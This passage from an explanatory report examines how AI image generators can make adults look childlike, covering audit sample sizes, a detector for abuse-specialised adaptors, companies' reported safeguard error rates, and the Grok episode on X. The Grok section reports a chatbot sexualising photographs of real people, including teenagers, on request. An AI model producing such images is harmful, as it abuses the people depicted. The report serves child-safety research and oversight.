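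Authorised testing could make portrait audits more useful. If an authorised British tester measured how often the same few models make adults look childlike in portraits and in sexual images, other developers would learn how well the first rate predicts the second. They could then test their own models with portraits alone, without producing anything illegal.

### How many images a test needs

Leaks may be rare, so the size of the test matters. The formula for Q also gives the number of images a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. For a leak that occurs once in 1,000 images, it is

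n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

so the tester needs 2,995 images. This assumes that whoever or whatever checks the images recognises every leak.

If the detector has a recall of R, the chance of detecting a leak in any one image falls from r to r × R, so the tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − rR) images.

| True leak rate | Perfect detector | Recall of 75% | Recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 398 | 598 |
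| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,993 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 39,942 | 59,914 |

Halving the detector's recall doubles the number of images a tester needs. With a recall of 50%, a tester who stopped at 2,995 images would have a 78% chance of finding a leak that occurs once in 1,000 images, compared with 95% at a recall of 100%.

False positives are a separate problem, because someone has to check every flagged image to find the real leaks. With a false positive rate of 5%, the detector would flag about 150 harmless images out of 2,995. With a recall of 75%, it would also flag about two of the three leaks a tester should expect. Checking that many clothed portraits would take an afternoon, but the flags would be worthless as evidence without that check.

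It is tempting to skip the review and subtract the expected false positives. If F is the share of images flagged and f is the false positive rate, the estimated leak rate is

r = (F − f) / (R − f)

In this example F is 5.07%, which gives the correct rate of 0.1%. But if the tester believed the false positive rate f was 4.9% rather than 5%, the estimate would be 0.24%. Few developers know their detector's false positive rate on their own model's images to within a tenth of a percentage point.

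The images also need to come from many different descriptions. Suppose a model leaks in 10% of the images for one description out of 100 and never for the others, for an overall rate of one in 1,000. If a tester makes 3,000 images, 30 for each description, the chance of seeing a leak is 96%. If the tester instead makes 300 images for each of ten randomly chosen descriptions, the chance falls to about 10%, because the faulty description will usually not be among them.

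Measuring how often a model leaks also takes many more images than finding a single leak. A tester who finds three leaks in 2,995 images can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 in 1,000. If a fix halves the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, a tester needs about 47,000 images from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

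The same arithmetic explains why developers cannot run this test on sexual images. A test with a 95% chance of finding a leak has, by definition, at least a 95% chance of creating an illegal image. An authorised tester would be just as likely to create one and would need secure arrangements for handling the results.

### An audit that makes no images

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a method for testing models without generating any images. It addresses deliberate misuse of open-weight models. Users often specialise such a model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of retraining that needs little computing power and produces a small file called an adaptor. Anyone can share the adaptor or attach it to the original model. Sites that host adaptors receive far too many to test by hand, and they cannot lawfully run a suspicious one to see what it produces.

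The method, called Gaussian probing, begins by attaching the adaptor to its base model and feeding in arrays of random numbers, with no prompt. The model starts to remove noise step by step, as it would for any picture, and software records the responses of selected inner layers. The process stops before the decoder turns anything into pixels. The software then averages the responses over m random inputs and T steps:

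Φ = (1 / mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is the j-th random input and Hₜ is the response of the inner layers at step t. The result, Φ, is a list of numbers summarising how the adaptor changes the model's behaviour. A simple classifier trained on adaptors of known type uses this list to label a new adaptor as safe, adult sexual content or CSAM.

Gaussian probing, which tests an adaptor with random inputs, is less affected by the adaptor's size than a classifier that reads the numbers in its file. In a collection of more than 1,000 adaptors from a public site, those for adult content tended to be larger than the safe ones, and a classifier that read the files used size as a shortcut. The researchers then removed the size differences without changing what the adaptors did. The chance that the file-reading classifier scored a randomly chosen adult-content adaptor higher than a randomly chosen safe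 one fell from 0.920 to 0.832. For Gaussian probing, it rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

The researchers tested the method on adaptors for three widely used open-weight models. Authorised organisations kept the CSAM adaptors throughout, and the researchers never possessed them or any abuse images. The last column of the table, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the lowest true recall compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence.

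| Type of base model | CSAM adaptors | Detected | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, with an older network design (U-Net) | 18 | 18 | 85% |
| Larger, also a U-Net | 34 | 34 | 92% |
| Largest, with a newer design (transformer) | 74 | 74 | 96% |

The 100% figure is recall, the share of CSAM adaptors the classifier detected, although MIT announced it as accuracy. The classifier also flagged some other adaptors as CSAM, including 4.21% of the safe ones for the largest model and under 1% for the two smaller models. Some of the flagged adult-content adaptors may be correct detections, since their makers could have included abuse material in the training pictures. Partly for security reasons, the researchers used only four random inputs for the largest model, compared with 512 for each of the others, which may have contributed to its higher error rate.

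Suppose a large site receives 100,000 adaptors, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. At the rate for the largest model, the method would flag all 100 along with about 4,200 safe ones, so only about 2% of the flags would be correct. The site could not check a flag by running the adaptor, so it would have to consider other evidence, such as the uploader's description, or hold the file back without proof.

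The researchers say their results show that the types can be separated in the data they had, and they do not claim near-perfect detection in practice. Others will find it difficult to confirm the results independently, because few people can lawfully get access to such adaptors. To avoid helping offenders, the paper does not explain how the researchers got access. Three of the paper's eight authors work for Thorn, which may also help organisations deploy the method and so has an interest in the result. In Britain, the new offence of possessing an image generator adapted for abuse was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, anyone who holds such an adaptor for an audit will need a defence, and the act provides one for work done to prevent or detect crime.

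Gaussian probing detects only deliberate specialisation, and only in a single adaptor trained directly on the harmful material. The researchers leave combinations of adaptors and complete base models to later work. Accidental leakage requires no harmful training. An adaptor trained on lawful pictures of adults could make people look younger, and the classifier would not be expected to label it as CSAM. Even a version for base models would only sort them into types. To measure how often leakage happens, a developer still has to generate several thousand pictures of clothed adults and have people judge their ages.

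## What image-generation companies report about their own safeguards

None of the company documents discussed here reports how often a request for an image of an adult produces someone who looks under 18. Most describe safeguards without giving figures, and a few include error rates for a single classifier or a whole filtering system. OpenAI publishes the most numbers, so most of the evidence here is about its products.

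### The usual layers

Large image services tend to combine five safeguards, which differ in how much they can do about leakage.

| Layer | What it examines | Can it stop leakage? |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data screening | Pictures and captions, before training | Possibly, by changing what the model learns about age |
| Refusal by a chat model | The user's request | Only if it also refuses sexual requests about adults |
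| Prompt check | The user's request | Only if it also blocks sexual requests about adults |
| Upload check | Pictures the user supplies | No, because the childlike figure does not exist yet |
| Output filter | The finished picture | Yes, if it recognises the figure as childlike |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes safeguards in the image generator that ChatGPT gained in March 2025. The chat model receives each request first and can refuse it. If it calls the image generator, text and image classifiers check the request and can block it. Classifiers for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and a "reasoning monitor" (a multimodal model trained on OpenAI's content rules) then check the generated image before the user sees it. OpenAI checks uploaded images with Thorn's hash matching and its classifier for new CSAM.

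Extra layers of safeguards also block harmless requests. OpenAI built an automatic test from thousands of conversations by outside testers. With only the prompt and output checks running, the system broke OpenAI's rules in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's refusals cut violations to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals to 14.4%. People building clothing apps complain in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, that the filter blocks ordinary sleepwear.

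An output filter can add little when users deliberately request sexual content. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that, in a test of nudity and suggestive content for the company's first video generator, the input checks stopped 97.25% of the violating samples, and adding the output check raised this to only 97.59%. The output check matters more than the input checks when a request for an adult unintentionally produces a childlike figure, because the request gives the input checks no sign of a child.

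### Rules on minors and adult sexual content

Banning adult sexual content helps prevent leakage without requiring a service to judge anyone's age. Suppose a model produces ten sexual images in which an adult looks like a child. A service that bans all sexual images and filters out 95% of them would show users 0.5 of the ten on average. A service that allows adult sexual content and relies on a child detector with 75% recall would show them 2.5.

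Most of the large providers restrict sexual content involving adults as well as minors. OpenAI's March 2025 rules aim to block erotic images. Google's safety policies for its Gemini image models cover sexually explicit content as well as CSAM. Meta's Community Standards, which apply across several of its products, prohibit adult nudity and sexual activity. McDowell writes that Runway screens its training data for sexual content involving adults or minors.

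xAI has chosen differently. Its Grok chatbot has an image and video feature with a "spicy" setting, as described in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*. Riana Pfefferkorn told the outlet that a company without a hard line will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas". For leakage, the grey area is the boundary between a young adult and an older teenager, where people and software are least reliable. In January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users after an outcry over sexualised images, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

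Rules on showing children at all vary more. Under OpenAI's March 2025 rules, users could generate photorealistic children from a written description if the image met its other safety rules, but they could not edit uploaded photographs of children. The distinction makes sense because an edited photograph involves a real child. In the first version of Sora, users could not animate pictures of realistic people under 18, but they could animate non-sexual cartoons and sketches of children.

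Civitai, a site that hosts other developers' models, bans all photorealistic depictions of minors. This simplifies filtering, because any realistic figure who looks under 18 breaks the rules, whether or not the image is sexual. But the ban also excludes realistic family scenes and school materials that show children, and the filter will still block some adults who look young.

OpenAI later moved towards rules based on appearance. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes tighter limits on any video made from an upload that may show a minor. A further note on the product's safeguards is dated 23 March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. SecurityBrief UK reports that the tighter limits in OpenAI's rules for uploaded photographs cover "children or young-looking people". This wording also suits generated people, because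 it doesn't depend on a true age.

### Model cards without child-safety figures

Google's recent model cards for image models report many measurements, but none of child safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives the model a score of 1106 ± 14 for editing pictures from doodles, on a scale based on human preferences. The card lists child sexual abuse material first among the content Google's policies aim to prevent, and describes red teaming and reviews by people outside the development team, but gives no failure rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) also reports measurements but none of child safety, and refers readers to the underlying language model's card for more safety details.

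An earlier card, Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, states that the model did at least as well as its predecessor in development tests for violence, hate and sexualisation, and that a separate team tested child safety. Without the predecessor's results, this comparison doesn't show how well the model's safeguards work.

Black Forest Labs (2026), which makes the FLUX family of open-weight models, reported in a February post that outside evaluators found less than a tenth as many serious vulnerabilities in FLUX.2 as in other leading open-weight image models. It also reported that training aimed at these weaknesses had reduced them by 77–98% before release.

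Outside testing is better evidence than a company's own testing, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how often the model still fails. If testers had succeeded in a hypothetical 60% of attempts before the extra training, they would still succeed in 1.2% to 13.8% afterwards. The company also writes that standard moderation can remove most or all of the remaining risk, but this helps only where someone runs that moderation. The figures also describe an older model. In an August disclosure, Black Forest Labs (2026) says its newest model, FLUX 3, reached the EU market on 16 July 2026.

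xAI does not appear to have published a model card for its image generator. Runway describes its layers and gives a count of 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, but no error rates. Meta reports that it checks generated content before users see it and believes its testing is "highly effective", also without a figure, in the progress report on the Safety by Design commitments discussed below.

### OpenAI's under-18 classifier

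For Sora, OpenAI built a classifier that predicts whether a picture shows anyone under 18. OpenAI designed it to flag realistic children and let cartoon children through, and tested it on 4,974 images.

| Type of image | Number | Flagged as a child | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictitious children | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
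| Fictitious adults | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

Recall was 97.9%, and precision was 1,555 out of 1,921 flags, or 81%. A reader might assume from the precision that one flagged picture in five showed an adult. In fact, 323 of the 366 false flags were drawings or other fictitious images of children. Among the realistic images alone, precision was 97.7%. For a filter meant to catch leakage in sexual images, flagging a drawn child would be correct. (The accuracies printed for the two groups of adults seem to have changed places, so the counts are the safer guide.)

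The Sora card acknowledges that age software may underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups. It gives no results by race, so readers can't tell whether the 36 adults came mostly from one group.

For the March 2025 image generator, OpenAI built on this classifier to make a new one that sorts images into three categories: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. An image showing both an adult and a child should be labeled "child". OpenAI tuned the classifier to treat doubtful cases as children, and warned that it might mistake younger-looking adults for minors. OpenAI tested it on close to 4,000 images.

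| Type of image | Number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 90.5% | 99% |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 80% | 77.6% |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 80% | 97% |

The card does not give a false positive rate, but one can be estimated from these figures. The classifier correctly flagged 97% of the 1,113 images with a photorealistic child, or about 1,080. At 80% precision, it must have flagged about 1,350 images in all (1,080 / 0.80), so about 270 flags were false. The test contained roughly 2,890 images without a photorealistic child, which makes the false positive rate about 9%.

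For photorealistic adults, the rate was about twice as high. A recall of 77.6% means the classifier mislabelled about 206 of the 919 adults. It overlooked only about 20 photorealistic people of any age, so it must have labelled at least 186 of those adults as children. That is about a fifth of the adults in the test, compared with 2.6% for the Sora classifier.

Recall for children was almost the same in both tests, so the newer classifier's extra caution did not visibly improve it. The newer test may have contained more people of doubtful age, which would make the results hard to compare. Neither card gives the ages of the people shown, so readers can't tell how many 16- or 17-year-olds the classifiers missed.

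More fundamentally, OpenAI used the March 2025 classifier to check uploads and stop people editing photographs of children, so its scores don't measure how well the output filter recognises a generated adult who looks fifteen.

### When few pictures show a child

About 28% of the images in the March 2025 test showed a photorealistic child. Precision would be much lower in a service where such images are rarer, even with the same 97% recall and 9% false positive rate. This table applies those rates to 100,000 images.

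| Share showing a child | Children found | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,700 | 8,100 | 54% |
| 1% | 970 | 8,910 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 97 | 8,991 | 1% |

If 1% of the pictures showed a child, about nine in ten flags would be wrong, even if the classifier performed as well as it did in the test.

Precision also depends on what the other pictures show. If they were all photorealistic adults and the classifier mistook a fifth of them for children, the 1% example would have 19,800 false flags and precision would fall to about 5%. If most were landscapes or drawings, precision would probably be well above 10%.

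A service can accept low precision when a flag only blocks an edit. A 22-year-old mistaken for a minor would be annoyed at not being able to change the background of a holiday photograph, but the same flag would be a poor reason to ban anyone. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company bans users who try to generate or upload CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. Someone who asked for an adult and received a childlike figure made no such attempt, so a reviewer needs to see the request as well as the picture.

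### How two layers performed together

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports what a prompt layer and an image layer caught separately and together. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts intended to produce pictures that broke its rules. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus decided whether it was a violation. OpenAI then checked which violations each layer would have caught.

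They tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before it generates an image. Thinking mode produced so few violations that they reran the prompts to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
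| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

If the two layers made independent errors, their combined recall in standard mode would be

1 − (1 − 0.873) × (1 − 0.772) = 0.971

The actual figure was 96.1%. The layers missed 27 pictures, about a third more than the 20 expected if their errors were independent. In thinking mode, the predicted figure was 87.9% and the measured figure was 87.5%. Multiplying error rates is therefore a fair approximation for these two layers, though slightly too optimistic.

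In OpenAI's Images 2.0 results, thinking mode cut the share of violating pictures by more than two-thirds, but the share that got past both layers hardly changed, at 27 of 3,112 pictures (0.87%) in standard mode and 58 of 6,944 (0.84%) in thinking mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures, and the violations that remained were evidently harder for both layers to recognise. Removing children from training data might similarly result in fewer childlike figures, but the remaining ones might look older and be harder to detect. The Images 2.0 results make this more plausible, although they come from a different safeguard and cover all kinds of violations.

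OpenAI emphasises a larger figure, the 99.1% of standard-mode pictures that were either harmless or caught by the filters. Most of these were harmless without filtering, so the figure describes the generator and the filters together and is not the filters' recall.

The 96.1% also overstates the protection against leakage, because part of it comes from the prompt layer. On a service that allowed sexual images of adults, a leaked picture would follow an acceptable request, so only the image layer could catch it. If that layer caught childlike figures at the same rate as violations in general, it would miss 12.7% of them in standard mode and 23.1% in thinking mode. The actual miss rates could be higher or lower, because the results combine categories such as violence and sexual content and do not report minors separately.

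The grader may also make the measured recall too high. Both the grader and the image layer are AI models judging pictures against OpenAI's rules, so they may overlook the same violations, and a violation that both missed would not be counted. A grader that mistook a sixteen-year-old for an adult, for example, would miss the failures that matter for leakage. Human ratings of a sample would help detect such errors.

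OpenAI's later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives results by category. On prompts meant to produce sexual images, the two new models showed the user a violating image 0.52% and 1.04% of the time, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four failures in 193 prompts. If so, the true rate for the model with one failure could be almost 3%. OpenAI reports that the differences are not statistically significant.

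In the sexual category, only 10–15% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, and the safeguards blocked nearly all the rest. Across all categories, more than three-quarters did. OpenAI's protection against sexual images therefore depends heavily on blocking. The card mentions several extra evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors but gives no results. It also no longer reports the prompt and image layers separately, so readers can't tell whether the image layer has improved.

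### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, the organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human announced voluntary commitments on child safety. Eleven companies have joined: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. xAI and Black Forest Labs are not among them. The commitments cover how companies develop, release and maintain their models, and All Tech Is Human says participants also agreed to publish progress updates.

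*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the first annual reports from all eleven companies, covering April 2024 to April 2025. Companies could answer a survey, refer to documents they had already published, or both. Thorn did not check the answers.

The companies promised to address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content, but many of their answers instead describe removing CSAM. Metaphysic, which makes AI-generated video for film studios, reports using its own software to separate the two kinds of picture. The software detects sexual content with about 95% accuracy and is generally less accurate at estimating age. Mistral AI removes all nudity from its image data, which avoids the need to estimate ages. In a companion article, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) concludes that more companies need a way to stop models combining harmless pictures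 of children with sexual content.

Two companies had not yet started checking their services' output for AI-generated CSAM. A third reported that its detectors for minors and sexual content were 75–80% accurate. Accuracy is a weak measure here because it depends on the mix of pictures tested. If a fifth of the pictures showed a minor, a detector for minors that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate but miss every minor.

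A company can also leave safeguards to its supplier without checking what they are. Mistral AI relied on Black Forest Labs for image generation but had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs did to reduce the risk of CSAM. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025) shows that Black Forest Labs had gained access to the British charity's detection tools in March 2025. Safeguards may well have existed, but Mistral could not know whether they covered its own product without asking.

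Testing varied just as widely. Google used more than 19,000 adversarial prompts on child safety and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, across text, images, video and audio. It did not report how many responses failed. Metaphysic had carried out two trial exercises and postponed regular red teaming while it worked on its data.

The report lists unfinished work only for companies that agreed to let Thorn analyse their answers. It includes these lists for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI, but not for Google, Meta or OpenAI. A company with a long list may therefore be more open than its competitors rather than less safe.

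The commitments have produced some public accountability. They gave outsiders their first common set of promises to compare with what companies did, and some of the companies' admissions are useful. However, reporting has slowed. Three smaller companies originally reported every quarter, and Metaphysic twice reported no further progress (Thorn, 2025). All participants have since moved to annual reports, and as of August 2026 Thorn's page listed no second annual report.

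### How far to trust self-reported evidence

Companies can measure things about their systems that outsiders can't, such as what each layer blocks before a user sees anything. Outsiders needed OpenAI's own data to calculate that its two layers miss some of the same pictures. Self-reports are also fairly convincing when they are unflattering. Metaphysic had little to gain from admitting that its age estimation was weaker than its sexual-content detection, and this is consistent with independent tests of age estimators.

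Favourable results warrant more caution because the company chooses the test pictures, the measure and whether to publish. Thorn also has a conflict of interest as an assessor because it supplies detection tools to companies whose progress it reports, including OpenAI.

Counts of blocked prompts are especially hard to interpret. Invoke, which runs an image-generation service, detected 73 prompts that broke its child-safety rules by October 2024 and 2,822 by January 2025, but it replaced an outside monitoring tool with its own between those dates. The rise could reflect more abuse, more users or a better detector, and the count doesn't show how many prompts the detector missed. A company with a poor detector would report fewer attempts and might look safer.

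Some figures are missing because US companies can't legally test whether their models produce CSAM, and OpenAI argues that this makes its safeguards harder to check. Detectors are easier to evaluate. OpenAI tested the direct detector it released in November 2026 with NCMEC's help, and the detector's model card gives results by age, race and sex. Outside auditors could do similar work, and a newer safety protocol that Thorn developed with the UK AI Security Institute is meant to support such audits.

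The most useful figures on leakage would come from auditing ordinary portraits, which requires no illegal material. Google already asks people to compare its models' images on qualities such as text rendering and doodle editing, so it has much of what it would need to ask them how old someone in an image looks.

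## What has been observed in systems in public use

People can use xAI's Grok chatbot inside the social network X, and around New Year 2026 millions of images it generated appeared there. Outsiders could count these images, whereas companies test their safeguards in private. Some of the images showed people who look under 18. Many of these seem to have started as photographs of real people, so the counts are better evidence of deliberate misuse than of unintended childlike appearance.

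### What Grok allowed and what X changed

In late 2025, anyone on X could tag Grok in a reply to another person's post and ask it to alter the photograph. A few words were enough to sexualise a picture of a real person, including a child, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. At least a quarter of them asked for an image. About 95% were replies, and in almost all of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. According to a later AI Forensics policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), users did not have to get round any safeguard.

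On 9 January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers. On 15 January, it announced measures to stop Grok creating intimate images of people on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from around half at the end of December to under 10% by 13–14 January. It interprets the drop as a sign of new safeguards. The subscription rule probably also contributed by changing who could request images. Verified users requested 22% of the images before the rule and virtually all of them afterwards.

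These changes applied to X, but Grok also runs as a separate website and app. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported in January that the app could still undress real people in images. In June, Wired journalists found dozens of non-consensual sexual images of celebrities on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers told Wired that filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people.

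Wired also found that Grok still made explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic. Unintended childlike appearance is most dangerous in this kind of content, because the model determines how old the person looks. None of the counts from the episode covers the apparent ages of these synthetic people.

### Two outside counts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that CCDH used GPT-4.1-mini, a small multimodal model from OpenAI, to assess whether each image was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and how old the people looked. Human reviewers then checked every image classed as showing a child to confirm that the person was clearly a minor.

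The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the number of sexualised images in the sample as 12,995, or 65%. Of these, 101 showed children, according to The New York Times (2026). CCDH scaled this number up to all the images:

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

A separate estimate put the number of cartoon-style images of children at about 9,900, which corresponds to only about 43 images in the sample.

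The total of 23,300 is based on a count of 101, so chance alone gives it a margin of error of about a fifth, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 such images, but 23,000 is near the middle of that range rather than at its lower end.

The true number may be higher than CCDH's estimate, because the human check removed adults whom GPT-4.1-mini had mistaken for children but could not find children it had missed. If GPT-4.1-mini missed one child in five, the sample would contain about 126 images of children and the estimate would rise to 29,000.

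Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users, without filtering them by content. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small multimodal model from Google, estimated the ages of the people shown and classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud looked through these and found 30 that showed girls or young women and met the report's test for minimal clothing.

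| | CCDH | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images examined | 20,000, drawn at random | 20,000, with no content filter |
| Age software | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Age category | Clearly a minor | 18 or younger |
| Images in the final count | 101 (0.5%) | 30 (0.15%) |

Chance cannot explain a threefold difference between samples of this size. The two groups covered different dates and used different tests for what counted as sexualised, and AI Forensics counted only female figures. It also did not claim that its sample represented all of Grok's output, and did not scale its figure up.

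The 2% figure includes harmless pictures and people who look 18, and therefore adult. AI Forensics' later brief describes the same 2% as people "appearing under 18". The change of wording matters because many doubtful cases are likely to be close to that age.

The New York Times made a third count, of 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. It used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, and reviewers checked a selection by hand. Neither model was used to assess age, so this count doesn't help estimate how many images showed children.

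### How a small age error can swamp a rare class

Few of the images showed children, so an estimate of their number depends heavily on how often the software mistakes adults for children. Suppose 100 of 20,000 sampled images show a child, and a classifier flags 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table scales the number of flagged images up to a total of 4.6 million images, with each sampled image representing 230.

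| | In the sample | Scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Images that show a child | 100 | 23,000 |
| Children flagged | 95 | 21,850 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 199 | 45,770 |
| All flags | 294 | 67,620 |

Without a human check, the estimate would be almost three times the true number. If the false positive rate were 2% instead of 1%, the estimate would rise by another 46,000, twice the true number. By contrast, a one-percentage-point change in recall would move the estimate by only 230.

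Red Hot Cyber reports an F1 score of 95% for CCDH's software. F1 scores depend on the proportion of test images that show children. The imaginary classifier would score 97% on a test set in which half the images did, but only 48% on the sample above. The score also doesn't show whether the software was equally good at judging age, realism and sexual content.

CCDH's human check is therefore the main reason to trust its estimate. Without a check like this, AI Forensics' 2% figure would have meant about 13 times as many images as the 30 it finally counted, although most of that gap comes from the clothing test rather than mistakes about age.

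### Accident or deliberate misuse

In most of the cases involving minors that Bouchaud describes, a teenager had posted a picture of herself and other users then asked Grok for sexualised changes. The person in the result looked young because the teenager in the photograph was young, so these are cases of misuse. A text-to-image model with no leakage could have produced the same images if it had accepted the requests.

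Among the adults in Bouchaud's sample, the median apparent age was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. Guilbeault and colleagues found a similar gap in web pictures, but the gap in Bouchaud's sample can't be taken as a measure of Grok's own tendencies, because it partly reflects whose photographs people chose to alter.

The childlike appearance in some of the counted images could still be accidental. When a model edits a photograph of a 20-year-old, it may redraw the face or body and make the person look 16. Neither group compared people's apparent ages before and after editing, so neither can say how often this happened. Researchers could measure it lawfully by having a model make harmless edits, such as adding a new background or a winter coat, and asking people to judge the age in both versions.

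The counts are also a poor way to find leakage. CCDH's reviewers kept only images of people who were clearly minors, a sensible rule for a public accusation. Figures that look childlike because of leakage are more likely to resemble older teenagers, and viewers often take real 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. The rule would exclude many of these figures, so the 0.5% isn't an upper limit on leakage either.

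The clearest hint that leakage may have played a part comes from Grok's separate service. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 user conversations with Grok, most of which contained sexual content. Some included synthetic people who the researchers suspected looked like minors, and AI Forensics referred the conversations to French regulators. The brief does not give the number of these cases or what the users had asked for, so they could be the result of leakage, deliberate requests, or both.

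### Why reports to NCMEC rose so steeply

The number of AI-related reports to NCMEC, which rose from 67,000 in 2024 to more than 1.5 million in 2025, is another possible source of evidence. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, the reports include chats and other activity involving generative AI, as well as generated images and videos.

NCMEC has published a partial breakdown of the 2025 total. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the others.

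| Reports in 2025 | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's AI services | 1,100,000 |
| Other reports of CSAM in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an upload | 30,000 |
| Everything else | 350,000 |

Amazon accounts for about 73% of the total. Its reports came from scans of data intended for training AI models, and they contained nothing investigators could act on. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes about 380,000 of these reports from the first half of 2025. All of them concerned known CSAM of real victims, which Amazon had found by hash matching. Amazon says none of the material it reported was AI-generated.

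Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting service, called the volume of Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse material in AI training data "an outlier" in an interview quoted by The Star (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). McNulty said that Amazon had provided almost no information about where the material came from. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that it would not have enough information to make the reports actionable. Scanning training data is good practice, so the huge number of reports partly reflects Amazon doing what child-safety groups ask.

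Excluding Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, which matches NAAG's figure. That is still roughly six times the 2024 total, but the comparison is imprecise because the 2024 total may include some reports from Amazon's new channel.

Even the smaller rise doesn't measure how often users get childlike figures they didn't ask for. Only about 7,000 reports, or one in 200, concern users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM, and these don't distinguish accidental from deliberate cases. Someone who asks for an adult and receives a childlike figure may delete the image without anyone reporting it. As with Invoke's count of blocked prompts, the number of reports also rises when companies scan more files or more people use image generators.

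NCMEC's reports also don't show how many images of adults people requested or how many of the results looked under 18. Counts from hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation have the same limitation, because they include only the generated images that somebody has found or reported.

### The investigations by December 2026

Within weeks of the Grok episode, French authorities and California's attorney general opened investigations, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The UK's Information Commissioner also opened an investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

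Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its case against the company that runs X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided in February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation. It also announced an audit of Grok on X, in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices during February and March.

In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that some accounts without a verified age had been able to access pornography on X in certain circumstances, and that X fixed this immediately. Ofcom had not yet made even a provisional finding that X broke the law, and the page gives no results from the audit. If Ofcom finds a breach,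 it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

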